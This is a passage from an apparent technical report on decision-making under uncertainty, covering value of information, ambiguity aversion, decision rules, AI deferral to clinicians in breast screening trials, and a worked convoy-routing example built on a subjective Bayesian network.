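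The example also shows why it helps to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Perfect knowledge of everything would be worth €2.3 million, but this includes the largest future load, which nobody can know in advance. Knowing that load alone would be worth €1.88 million, and perfect knowledge of the epistemic quantities alone would be worth €0.92 million. Straub and colleagues recommend quoting €0.92 million rather than €2.3 million, since research could never provide the knowledge needed for the larger figure.

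All of this requires a second-order distribution that we have reason to trust, and Hullman and colleagues note that neither calibration nor ordinary training provides one. If a network overstates the evidence tenfold, making another observation will seem almost worthless.

### Choices that repeat

A hospital that will treat many patients can learn from the early ones. With two patients, giving A first yields 0.600 + 0.622 = 1.222 expected successes, compared with 1.200 for giving B first. With 1,000 patients, learning A's true rate could add as many as about 60 successes. Starting with A, the less familiar treatment, is therefore better, although the first patient's chance of success is the same either way.

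If the hospital has to commit to one treatment for all 1,000 patients, it expects 600 successes with either, but the standard deviation is 148 for A and 16 for B. Chance variation averages out across patients, whereas an error in the estimated success rate affects all of them. A hospital that would find 300 successes disastrous has a good reason to pick B, and can justify that choice within expected utility theory by giving very bad totals a very low utility.

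### Combining reports

Now suppose a second hospital reports that each treatment worked for only 2 of 10 patients. Adding these results to the earlier counts moves A from 6 of 10 to 8 of 20, or 40%, and B from 6,000 of 10,000 to 6,002 of 10,010, still about 60%. The doctor should now choose B. Knowing only that both treatments had a 60% success rate at first would not be enough to reach this decision, because the combined rates depend on how many patients were behind each percentage. Adding the counts assumes that the two hospitals treat similar patients and that no patient is counted twice.

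*Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same property to make an evidential classifier more cautious. It shapes the Dirichlet prior using a table of the costs of mistaking each class for each other class. The classifier picks the most likely class when the network has plenty of evidence, because the prior then has little effect, but when evidence is thin the prior dominates and steers it away from costly mistakes. In the paper's experiments, this reduced costs compared with both the original evidential method and a leading cost-sensitive one.

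Such an opinion mixes beliefs with costs. This is fine for a robot that acts alone, but a user with different costs can't reuse the opinion, and neither can a Bayesian network that takes only evidence as input.

### Aversion to unknown odds

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that expected utility can't explain. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. You name a colour, pick an urn, and win $100 if you draw a ball of that colour. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they name. Preferring it for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. *Freedom* (2013) cites a 1989 study by Smithson that found a similar aversion to vague second-order probabilities, at least in gambles that offer a gain.

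Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin model (1989) formalises it as a rule in which the decision maker considers a set of plausible probabilities and ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over that set. If red's chance in the second urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a $100 bet on it counts as $30, compared with $50 for the first urn. If we use the treatments' 95% ranges as the sets, A counts as 0.30 and B as 0.59, so the rule favours B. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) uses "ambiguity neutrality" for the contrasting behaviour of someone who recognises that the odds are unknown but still chooses as if a single average probability were correct.

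Bayesians, who hold that a rational person should average over all uncertainty, have two good arguments against the maxmin rule. One is that tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to name removes the ambiguity, because the chance of winning from the second urn is then exactly 50% whatever the mix. A maxmin chooser should therefore accept that urn before the toss, but once the toss has settled the colour, they value the bet at $30 again and want to back out.

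A maxmin chooser may also pay to avoid free information. Suppose they hold a $100 bet that a fair coin landed heads, which is worth $50. Someone draws a ball from the second urn and offers to tell them whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they hear "match", the chance of heads becomes the unknown chance of red, which could be as low as 30%, so they value the bet at only $30. They value it at $30 after "no match" too, because the chance of black could also be as low as 30%. The chooser would therefore pay up to $20 not to hear the answer.

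Defenders reply that people can avoid both traps by fixing a plan in advance and keeping to it. More fundamentally, they point out that the Bayesian average is only as good as the second-order distribution. Ten cases and a uniform prior are a weak basis for that distribution, so it is more honest to admit to not having one than to invent it.

For a decision aid, how often a choice comes up probably matters more than whether preferring the known option is right in principle. That preference is reasonable when the choice is irreversible, made only once, and based on a poorly supported prior. When the choice repeats, it is a disadvantage, because a hospital that always avoids treatment A never finds out whether A is better. In either case, the aid should report its probabilities unaltered and apply any caution when it chooses the action, where the user can see and change it.

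### Four decision rules

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, a set of lecture notes, matches decision rules to what the decision-maker wants and knows. An invented patient with a fever shows how much the rules can differ. Similar past cases suggest a 70% chance of a virus, 22% of a bacterial infection and 8% of a fungal one. The utilities run from 0 to 100:

| | Virus (70%) | Bacteria (22%) | Fungus (8%) |
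|---|---|---|---|
| Rest at home | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Antibiotic | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Hospital | 60 | 70 | 65 |

Under the **expected utility** rule, the decision maker averages each action's utilities, weighted by the outcome probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest average. This suits someone who cares about average results and has good posterior probabilities, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes given the observation. If the probabilities come from a fixed, calibrated classifier, acting as if they were true is the best policy on average among those that use only the classifier's output. It may still be a poor policy for a particular patient.

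**Value at risk** is the highest utility that an action reaches with at least a chosen probability, here 90%. The antibiotic scores 80, because a virus or bacteria causes 92% of cases and the antibiotic gives at least 80 in both. This measure suits someone who has to promise a minimum result and can tolerate missing it in one case in ten.

**Robust choice over a set of distributions** judges each action by its lowest expected utility across all distributions close enough to the observed frequencies to be plausible. Simeone's formula sets how far a distribution may differ from those frequencies. For three possible causes and 95% confidence, data from 50 past patients allow up to 23 percentage points of probability to move between causes. The limit falls to 16 points with 100 patients and 5 with 1,000. This method suits someone with limited data and no model they trust.

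**Bayesian averaging** starts with a prior over possible models, updates it with the data, and chooses the action that maximises expected utility under the averaged prediction. It needs less data than the robust rule if the family of models is about right, but a wrong family introduces an error that more data can't remove.

| Rule | Rest | Antibiotic | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | **78.8** | 76.6 | 62.6 |
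| Value at risk, 90% | 40 | **80** | 60 |
| Robust, 50 past patients | 56.3 | 58.6 | **60.4** |
| Robust, 100 past patients | 62.9 | **63.9** | 61.0 |
| Robust, 1,000 past patients | **73.8** | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Bayesian averaging, 50 past patients, uniform prior | **77.0** | 75.7 | 62.7 |

The observed frequencies are the same in every row, but the best action under the robust rule changes twice as the number of past patients grows. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose rest even with 50 past patients.

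The robust rule is conservative, but it guarantees that, with at least 95% probability over the data the doctor might have collected, the chosen action's true expected utility is no lower than its score in the table. A plain average from past data has no such guarantee. Simeone shows that, with a fair amount of data, this average overestimates a given action's expected utility about half the time.

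### Why a prediction set is enough for value at risk

A prediction set contains much less information than a full set of probabilities, so it seems a poor basis for a decision. Simeone proves that someone who cares about value at risk loses nothing by using one, if it is the right set. They then choose the action with the best worst case within the set. The proof has two parts:

1. Take any set that contains the true state at least 90% of the time, and any action. The action's utility is at least its worst value in the set whenever the set contains the truth, so at least 90% of the time. The worst case in the set is therefore never better than the action's value at risk.
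2. Now take the action with the best value at risk, and put into the set every state where its utility is at least that high. By definition, this set contains the truth at least 90% of the time, and the action's worst case in it equals its value at risk.

So the best worst case over all valid sets equals the best value at risk. For the fever patient, the right set contains virus and bacteria. The worst-case values over this set are 40 for rest, 80 for the antibiotic and 60 for the hospital, so the antibiotic is again the best choice.

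This version requires 90% coverage for each patient, which nobody can guarantee from data alone. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching result for coverage on average over patients, which conformal prediction provides. It also shows that the best sets depend on the utilities. An ordinary conformal set keeps the more probable answers without considering utilities, so it is safe but may lead to a worse action than necessary. The paper's algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, uses the user's utilities to build the sets. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, the algorithm gave higher utility than existing methods at the same level of safety.

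The best set leaves out the states in which the chosen action does worst. The fever patient's set omits the fungal infection, where the antibiotic scores only 10, and the value at risk would be the same if the antibiotic scored zero there. Where the severity of failures matters, Simeone therefore recommends using conditional value at risk instead, which is the average utility over the worst 10% of outcomes. It is 8 for rest, 24 for the antibiotic and 60 for the hospital, so a doctor who worries about how bad the failures are should choose the hospital.

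### Abstaining and deferring

The available actions can include deferral, which means passing a case to a person or another system instead of answering. Under Chow's rule, a model answers only if the expected loss from a mistake is lower than the loss from deferring.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs $1,000 and a specialist's review costs $100. If the specialist is always right, the system should defer whenever its top probability is below 90%, because answering then has an expected cost above $100. If the specialist gets 4% of the deferred cases wrong, the expected cost of deferring rises to $100 + $40 = $140, and the threshold falls to 86%.

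This calculation uses only the projected probability, which fits the earlier point, which Hofman and colleagues also proved, that total expected loss is the best basis for dropping cases. The epistemic part can still help identify when the projected probability is unreliable and determine whether another scan or test would settle the matter before a person spends time on the case.

Chow's rule needs an estimate of the person's error rate, which varies from case to case. Learning to defer estimates it from past cases with records of the system's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) adds uncertainty estimates to such a method. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, the resulting system deferred 36% of patients, while the version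 without uncertainty estimates deferred 69% to reach the same F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, uses a diagnostic AI's confidence scores to learn when to rely on the AI and when to defer to a clinician. On a large set of UK mammograms, it cut false positives by 25% compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These results come from simulations on stored records, in settings that Google DeepMind calls hypothetical.

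### Evidence from breast screening

Later mammogram studies have come closer to practice. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues of 41,469 past exams. They set uncertainty thresholds using exams from half the women and tested them on exams from the other half. The AI decided alone when its uncertainty was below the threshold, and two radiologists read the rest.

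The AI's result was classed as certain for 38% of exams. Cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every exam, and the rate of women recalled for more tests was also almost unchanged. The best uncertainty measure tested was the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region. This entropy measures total uncertainty, so its performance is consistent with Hofman and colleagues' result. One cancer that radiologists had found would have been missed because the AI gave a wrong result that was classed as certain. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so less of the work of reading their exams is saved.

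Two larger trials used the AI's risk score instead of a separate uncertainty estimate. If the AI is well calibrated, this makes little difference for low-risk exams, because a risk close to zero is also a confident answer. According to cancer.fr, AITIC, a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, applied both ways of reading to every woman. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports the results, which were published in March 2026. Radiologists read only about a third of the exams, and the strategy found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. The radiologists had AI support for the exams they did read, so the extra cancers may be due more to that support than to the sorting.

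In the Swedish MASAI trial, a radiologist read every exam, and the AI's risk score determined whether a second radiologist also read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the final results for 105,934 randomly assigned women. Cancers found between screenings, many of which screening had missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

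Together, these results are good evidence that it is safe to use an AI score to decide how much human attention a mammogram gets. They are weaker evidence for using second-order estimates, because neither trial used one and a simpler measure worked best in the Dutch study.

### When deferral fails

Deferral reduces errors only if the person does better than the system on the deferred cases. In the earlier example, a classifier made 60 errors on its 200 most doubtful cases. Suppose those cases are scans that the classifier defers to a doctor. If the doctor has a 10% error rate, she makes 20 mistakes, 40 fewer than the classifier. If the scans are just as hard for the doctor and she gets 30% wrong, she also makes 60 mistakes, and the hospital has paid for 200 reviews without reducing errors.

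Combining a model with a human expert works better when the two have different strengths. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* describes a model that predicts how completely surgeons can remove a brain tumour. The cases that the model got wrong with the least confidence were about as difficult for the human expert as for the model. In a comparison of ten new cases, the expert's accuracy was 0.53 and the model's was 0.73. By contrast, in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. A system that divided the cases between them needed a radiologist for only 8–26% of patients.

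Handing cases over may not be the best way to divide the work either. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which teams of people and AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. But *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team, in which AI assistance did not improve performance on average and uncertain AI advice made it worse. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, with AI advice only when they are unsure.

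Deferring too many cases can also overload the reviewer. Suppose a doctor can review 100 scans a day with a 10% error rate, but the rate rises to 25% when rushing through 200. Deferring all 200 doubtful scans leads to 50 mistakes. If the AI would get 40 of the 100 most doubtful scans wrong and 20 of the other 100, deferring only the most doubtful 100 leads to 30 mistakes, 10 by the doctor and 20 by the AI. The review cost in Chow's rule should therefore include the harm to other cases in the queue, and a team has to measure it. In the UK's GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers took a second look whenever the AI recommended recalling a woman whom the first readers had cleared, and a researcher timed these reviews with a stopwatch.

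Average workload is also a poor predictor of peak workload. If a clinic installs a new scanner, every image may differ from the AI's training data, and the deferral rate can jump from 20% to nearly 100% overnight. A system that relies on deferral needs a limit on how many cases it defers and a safe default for the rest, such as an action with an acceptable result in every state that fits the observation. For the fever patient, the default would be the hospital, which never scores below 60.

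## A worked example: choosing a route for a convoy

The 2018 demonstration by Kaplan and colleagues applies both layers of their decision aid to a single choice. A peacekeeping force has recently taken control of a city, and its commander must send medical supplies from headquarters to a hospital. Two factions, the Capulets and the Montagues, live in the city. Route A goes through the centre of Capulet territory, Route B follows the border between the two territories and passes the market, and Route C goes through the centre of Montague territory. The commander has to pick a route and decide how heavily to protect the convoy.

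How safe each route is depends on how the factions feel about the force that day, which the commander can't see directly. Indirect evidence comes from attendance at each faction's civic centre, which tends to rise when the faction turns hostile, and from a camera at the market, whose video a neural network classifies as normal or violent. A Bayesian network connects this evidence to the safety of each route.

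| Variable | True probability |
|---|---|
| Capulets friendly | 0.9 |
| Montagues friendly | 0.1 |
| Attendance normal at a faction's centre | 0.8 if the faction is friendly, 0.1 if hostile |
| Market normal | 0.99 if at least one faction is friendly, 0.01 if both are hostile |
| Route A safe | 0.9 if the Capulets are friendly, 0.1 if hostile |
| Route B safe | 0.9 if the market is normal, 0.1 if violent |
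| Route C safe | 0.9 if the Montagues are friendly, 0.1 if hostile |

The commander doesn't know these numbers. The force has learned an opinion for each entry from 100 days of intelligence reports, and belief propagation carries the uncertainty in those opinions through to the routes.

### Five situations

Kaplan and colleagues give the resulting opinions for five sets of observations. For each route, the table gives the belief that it is safe, with the uncertainty mass in brackets. The belief that the route is dangerous is one minus the sum of these two numbers. The situation names were added for this report.

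| Situation | Capulet attendance | Montague attendance | Camera | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No observations | – | – | – | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.77 (0.02) | 0.21 (0.02) |
| Typical day | Normal | High | Normal | 0.92 (0.02) | 0.91 (0.02) | 0.13 (0.03) |
| Quiet day | Normal | Normal | Normal | 0.90 (0.02) | 0.91 (0.02) | 0.54 (0.09) |
| Reported violence | Normal | Normal | Violent | 0.66 (0.19) | 0.02 (0.48) | 0.54 (0.09) |
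| Unreadable footage | Normal | Normal | No evidence | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.79 (0.13) | 0.55 (0.09) |

When the camera recognises the scene, its own opinion has a belief of 0.95 in the reported activity and an uncertainty of 0.05.

With no observations, the opinions reflect that the Capulets are usually friendly and the Montagues usually aren't. An uncertainty of 0.02 corresponds to a Dirichlet strength of 100, so each answer is based on nearly the whole record.

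On a typical day, the evidence fits that pattern. Normal attendance suggests the Capulets are friendly, high attendance suggests the Montagues are hostile, and a normal market makes it unlikely that both are hostile. Routes A and B look safer than before, and Route C looks more dangerous. The uncertainty hardly rises because this combination of attendance figures occurs on about 61% of days.

The quiet day differs only in the Montagues' attendance, which is now normal. They may be friendly, so the belief that Route C is safe rises from 0.13 to 0.54. But the Montagues are friendly on only about one day in ten, so the force has few records of Route C on such days. The uncertainty therefore triples to 0.09, which corresponds to a strength of about 22.

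A report of violence conflicts with the attendance figures, because violence is likely only when both factions are hostile. By the true table, a day with both violence and normal attendance at both centres occurs about once in 470 days, so a 100-day record has an 81% chance of containing no such day. Route B's uncertainty therefore rises to 0.48, which corresponds to a strength of about 4, including 2 from the prior. Route A also becomes more uncertain, since violence would suggest that the Capulets have turned hostile.

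Unreadable footage gives the camera network no evidence for either class. Route B depends directly on the market, so its uncertainty rises the most, to 0.13. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a clear result from the camera could shift the estimate for Route B a long way in either direction, so the commander asks staff to watch the video.

### Checking the reported violence

The demonstration's true probabilities are published, so the correct answers can be calculated. The most demanding case is reported violence. Splitting the camera's 0.05 uncertainty equally gives 0.975 for violence and 0.025 for normal activity. The calculation treats these as likelihoods, so the camera is 39 times as likely to send this message if the market is violent as if it is normal.

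For each of the four combinations of dispositions, we multiply the prior probability by the probability of normal attendance at both centres and by the likelihood of the camera's message. That likelihood is 0.99 × 0.025 + 0.01 × 0.975 = 0.0345 if at least one faction is friendly, and 0.9655 if both are hostile.

| Capulets, Montagues | Prior | After attendance | After camera | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
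| Friendly, friendly | 0.09 | 0.0576 | 0.00199 | 38.8% |
| Friendly, hostile | 0.81 | 0.0648 | 0.00224 | 43.7% |
| Hostile, friendly | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.00003 | 0.5% |
| Hostile, hostile | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.00087 | 17.0% |

The Capulets are friendly with probability 0.825, so Route A is safe with probability 0.9 × 0.825 + 0.1 × 0.175 = 0.76. The Montagues are friendly with probability 0.394, so Route C is safe with probability 0.41. The same method gives a probability of 0.4 that the market is actually violent, so Route B is safe with probability 0.58.

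The probability of violence is only 40%, despite the high confidence reported in the camera's message, because it was just 1.7% before the message, based on the attendance figures. A false alarm is therefore still more likely than real violence.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published probability of safety | 0.755 | 0.26 | 0.585 |
| True probability of safety | 0.760 | 0.577 | 0.415 |
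| Error | 0.005 | 0.317 | 0.170 |
| Published uncertainty mass | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Standard deviation implied by the opinion | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Route B had the largest error and the largest uncertainty, so the warning there was useful. Route C's error was more than 30 times as large as Route A's, but its uncertainty was less than half as large, so there was no similar warning. The published probabilities also ranked Route C above Route B, although Route B is safer. Route C's low uncertainty and its published probability would each have given a commander who was wary of uncertainty a misleading reason to prefer it.

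The errors for Routes B and C don't prove that the method is badly calibrated. Each is about 1.6 or 1.7 standard deviations, and a well-calibrated method would produce errors that large roughly one time in ten. The two errors also come from the same learned network, so they are not independent. In Kaplan's Army slides, the propagation method predicted an error of 0.110 on a simulated nine-variable network learned from 50 cases, and the actual error was 0.112. Those figures are averages over many trials, whereas the convoy example has only one 100-day record.

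In the other four situations, the published probabilities for Routes A and B are within 0.05 of the true ones. The probability for Route C is too high by 0.11 on the quiet day and by 0.12 when the footage is unreadable, which is a little over one standard deviation.

### A table cell based on nine days

Much of the error on Route B probably comes from the cell of the market table for days when both factions are friendly. There are about nine such days in 100, and normally none of them would be violent. With a uniform prior, the learned probability of violence on such a day is then (0 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 9%, when the true figure is 1%. The learned network therefore overestimates the probability that the market is violent while both factions are friendly, which makes Route B look too dangerous and Route C too safe.

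To test this explanation, suppose the 100 days contain the average number of each kind of day, rounded to whole days. A network learned from that record gives safety probabilities of 0.76, 0.35 and 0.53 for the three routes. The errors on Routes B and C are in the same direction as the published ones and about 70% as large.

The published opinions support the explanation too. The probabilities for unreadable footage should be an average of those for the quiet day and for reported violence, weighted by how often the camera would send each message. The figures for Routes A and B fit if the learned network assigned a probability of about 10% to a report of violence, when the true probability is 4%.

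A builder could reduce this error without collecting more data. If experts know that violence is equally rare whenever at least one faction is friendly, the three cells for those days can share one estimate based on 91 days. With the average record, the probabilities become 0.73, 0.47 and 0.37, which puts the routes in the right order.

### What the errors would cost

Whether the errors matter depends on what the commander stands to lose. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 units to a failed convoy and 10 to sending a heavy escort, which prevents 80% of failures. These loss values are invented, and we assume that a convoy fails whenever its route is dangerous unless an escort prevents it. The escort is worth sending if the chance of failure without it is above 12.5%, because at 12.5% it reduces the expected loss by 10 units (80% of 12.5), which equals the loss from sending it.

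With these losses, choosing by the published probabilities works very well. In all five situations, it gives the best action or one whose expected loss is within 0.03 of the best. After the report of violence, for example, Route A with an escort is the best choice under both the published and the true probabilities.

The errors would matter if Route A were closed. The published probabilities would then favour Route C with an escort, whose true expected loss is 21.7, even though Route B with an escort has an expected loss of 18.5.

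### What the footage is worth

In Kaplan and colleagues' example, the commander has staff watch the unreadable footage but doesn't calculate whether it is worth their time. The value-of-information formula does this. Suppose the staff can always tell whether the market is violent, and waiting for them has no downside.

1. **Without the footage,** Route A fails with probability 0.111 and Route B with probability 0.114. The best choice is Route A without an escort, with an expected loss of 11.10. Adding the escort would raise the loss to 12.22.
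2. **If the footage shows a normal market,** which has a probability of 98.29%, Route B fails with probability 0.1. The best choice is Route B without an escort, with an expected loss of 10.
3. **If the footage shows violence,** which has a probability of 1.71%, Route A fails with probability 0.439. The best choice is Route A with an escort, with an expected loss of 10 + 0.2 × 43.9 = 18.78.
4. **The average with the footage** is 0.9829 × 10 + 0.0171 × 18.78 = 10.15.
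5. **The value of the footage** is 11.10 − 10.15 = 0.95.

If losing the convoy would cost $1 million, watching the footage is worth about $9,500, far more than half an hour of an analyst's time costs. Slightly more than half of that value comes from the likely case, where the market is normal and the commander can switch from Route A to the slightly safer Route B. The rest comes from sending an escort in the rare case of violence. If the commander had to send an escort whatever the footage showed, watching it would be worth only 0.10.

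The same calculation for the other camera messages gives a surprising result:

| Camera's message, with both attendances normal | Value of watching the footage |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 |
| No evidence | 0.95 |
| Violent | 1.25 |

Checking the footage is most useful when the camera confidently reports violence, because there is a 60% chance that the report is wrong and the escort is unnecessary. A system that triggered a human check only when the camera was uncertain would miss this case. The commander should look at the footage when it could change the plan. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the same point when they argue that uncertainty should be measured by its effect on the decision.

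These values come from the true table, which no real commander would have. For a slightly less reliable source, such as a second camera that recognises the scene and is wrong 2.5% of the time, the published opinions give a value of roughly 1.8. This is about twice the true value of 0.86, mainly because the learned network predicts violence too often.

### The dance

In the story, the footage shows a synchronised dance, not violence or an ordinary market. The neural network never saw such a dance in training. The commander consults experts, who explain that it is an ancient ritual two tribes in the region perform when preparing to attack a common outside enemy. The commander sends the convoy with heavy armed support on the ground and in the air.

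The Bayesian network can't represent this discovery. Its market variable has only two states, and the dance isn't violent, so an analyst who had to classify the footage would enter "normal". The network would then give Route B a 90% chance of safety, and a commander who relied on it would wrongly send the convoy without an escort.

Updating the network to show that both factions had become hostile would not help. Route B's safety depends only on the market, so with a normal market the route's probability of being safe would still be 90%. The network also treats the two factions' dispositions as independent, which rules out an alliance between them.

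For the same reason, the value of 0.95 leaves out the most important thing the staff learned. Economists study a general version of this problem, called unawareness, which *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) defines as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A commander who doesn't know whether the market is violent lacks information, but one who has never heard of the ritual can't ask about it. According to *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in 1998 that standard models, which start from a fixed list of possible states, can't represent partial unawareness. A person in such a model is aware of either the entire list or none of it.

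A planner can still make a rough allowance. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an unreadable scene signals a danger that would raise the failure rate to 90% on every route, and that the staff would recognise it. The footage is then worth 1.56 instead of 0.95. The result depends on the 1%, which is a guess, but guessing is probably better than leaving the possibility out, which amounts to assuming a chance of zero.

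The camera's uncertainty was useful because it made people look at the scene. An ordinary classifier would have had to output one of its two labels. If it had output "normal", the commander would have taken Route B without an escort, as on a quiet day.

### Would a real camera notice?

Kaplan and colleagues chose the camera's opinions by hand, including its complete uncertainty about the dance. No neural network processed any video. The tests of evidential networks on photographs showed that such a network is not guaranteed to assign high uncertainty to an unfamiliar input.

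Video has also been a hard case. Bao, Yu and Kong (2021), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, trained evidential networks on one collection of human actions and tested whether their uncertainty was higher for clips from two other collections. Their method gave a random unfamiliar clip higher uncertainty than a random familiar one 77–87% of the time, depending on the network design and the collection. Ranking clips by ordinary softmax confidence was right 76–83% of the time. The evidential method was better in every comparison, but only by 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

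The gain also depended on adding a term that penalises confident mistakes and a component that discourages the network from relying on the background. In the one comparison without either addition, the basic evidential method scored 77.1%, slightly below softmax at 78.0%.

The background is a particular worry for the market camera. Bao and colleagues found that, of all the unfamiliar actions, their network most often mistook shooting a ball for a familiar one, and it tended to label it as archery. They attribute this to the large areas of grass in videos of both. A dance at the market would have the same stalls, paving and crowds as every normal day in the training data, so a network that relied on the background could well label it "normal" with high confidence.

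General-purpose models that accept video are another option, since they were trained on many more kinds of scene. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google has since superseded, on labelling short surveillance clips as normal or anomalous. The model was strongly biased towards "normal". With three-second clips and one of the prompts, it found only 4% of the anomalies in a standard test set. Adding a list of the kinds of anomaly to look for raised this to 53%, and 81% of its alarms were then correct. This was the best result on that test set, and results were worse on a second one. Such a list would also leave out anomalies that nobody expects, such as a war dance.

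The calculation above treats 0.975 and 0.025 as likelihoods, but a classifier normally outputs a probability of violence that depends on the mix of clips it was trained on. The two are equivalent only if half the training clips were normal and half were violent. If 10% of the clips were violent, an output of 97.5% would mean that the video was about 350 times as likely under violence, rather than 39 times. Route B's probability of safety would then be 0.21 instead of 0.58. To correct for this, the builder has to divide the output for each class by that class's share of the training clips before passing the result to the Bayesian network.

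### What a real test would need

Later work improved the parts separately. The circuit method of Cerutti and colleagues removed the independence assumption in the upper layer. *Uncertainty-aware Situational Understanding* (Tomsett, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019) proposed three ways to find which reasoning paths in a subjective Bayesian network cause low confidence, so that a team knows what data to collect, and evaluated them on a case study developed with professional intelligence analysts. *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020) presented software for experiments that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning in dense urban areas. This software could run a version of the convoy problem.

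However, there does not appear to be a published field trial or simulation that connects a trained evidential video network to a subjective Bayesian network and measures the resulting route choices. A convincing test would need several things:

- **Real footage of unfamiliar events.** The team should film dances, weddings and parades at the same market as the training footage, so that the network can't use the background to recognise them as unusual.
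- **Many learned networks.** A single 100-day record can be lucky or unlucky. A simulation can draw thousands of records from the true table and check how often the stated ranges contain the true probabilities, especially for rare observations.
- **Records that cover every variable and route.** Kaplan and colleagues list the dispositions, attendance and route conditions among the force's reports, but not market activity, which the network also has to learn. A real force would also avoid Route C on most days, so it might have little information about when that route is safe.
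- **A simpler system for comparison.** An ordinary classifier and a Bayesian network with single probabilities should face the same cases, with both systems judged by the losses that follow from their advice. In the five published situations, single probabilities were enough to choose a good action.
- **Surprises written by outsiders.** People who didn't build the network should invent some of the events. Otherwise the test will contain only surprises that the builders had already thought of.

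The most interesting case is violence on a day when both centres have normal attendance. It would be hard to test in a field trial because it would occur only about three times in four years, so the team would have to stage or simulate it.

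## Planning over many steps and with language models

The commander in the convoy example chose a route once and could not change it. A real convoy can turn round at a damaged bridge and try another road. Driving to the bridge also shows whether it is open, and the planner can then revise the rest of the plan. But a mistake early in a long plan can spoil everything after it. This kind of planning requires a policy, which gives an action for every situation that might come up, instead of a fixed list of steps.

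### A detour to look

*High Level Path Planning with Uncertainty* (Qi and Poole, 1991) adds uncertain roads to an ordinary route map. Each uncertain road has a travel time and a probability of being passable, and the traveller must reach one end of the road to learn whether it is passable.

Their smallest example has four places. With invented times, suppose a convoy has to get from A to B, and the direct road takes 60 minutes. It could also drive 10 minutes to C, where a bridge leads to D and on to B, another 20 minutes in all. If the bridge is closed, the convoy has to go back to A and take the direct road, which takes 70 minutes from C. If the bridge is open with probability p, the detour has this expected time in minutes:

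10 + 20p + 70(1 − p) = 80 − 50p

When p is 0.8, the trip takes 40 minutes on average, so going to look saves 20 minutes. The detour saves time on average whenever p is above 0.4. A planner that treated each road as open or closed, whichever was more probable, would ignore the bridge at p = 0.45, even though going to look would be slightly faster on average.

The best plan also depends on the goal. The detour can take up to 80 minutes, so a commander who cares only about the worst case should take the direct road. If the supplies are useless after 45 minutes, the bridge is the only chance of arriving in time.

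To find the best policy on a larger map, the planner has to track the convoy's position and whether each uncertain road is known to be open, known to be closed or not yet seen. Ten uncertain roads give 59,049 combinations of these states for each position, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

### When one bridge is evidence about another

For a single choice, only the projected probability mattered, but it is not enough when an early step provides evidence about a later one, even if the convoy makes only one trip.

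Suppose the convoy finds the first bridge closed. A second bridge is 20 minutes beyond C, and B is 15 minutes past it. If the second bridge is closed too, the convoy must return to C and take the 70-minute route through A. The same flood hit both bridges, so they share one unknown chance of having survived. The table uses the coin formulas to compare a planner with records of three similar bridges to one with records of 498.

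| Past record | Chance for each bridge at first | Chance for the second once the first is closed | Expected minutes, second bridge | Minutes, going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 open, 1 closed | 0.600 | 0.500 | 72.5 | **70** |
| 299 open, 199 closed | 0.600 | 0.599 | **65.1** | 70 |

Both planners started with the same probability, but after finding one bridge closed, the planner with little past data should turn back. The other has more data, so one closed bridge should barely change its estimate. Qi and Poole's method would not capture this difference, because it assumes that uncertain roads are independent of one another.

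### Hidden states

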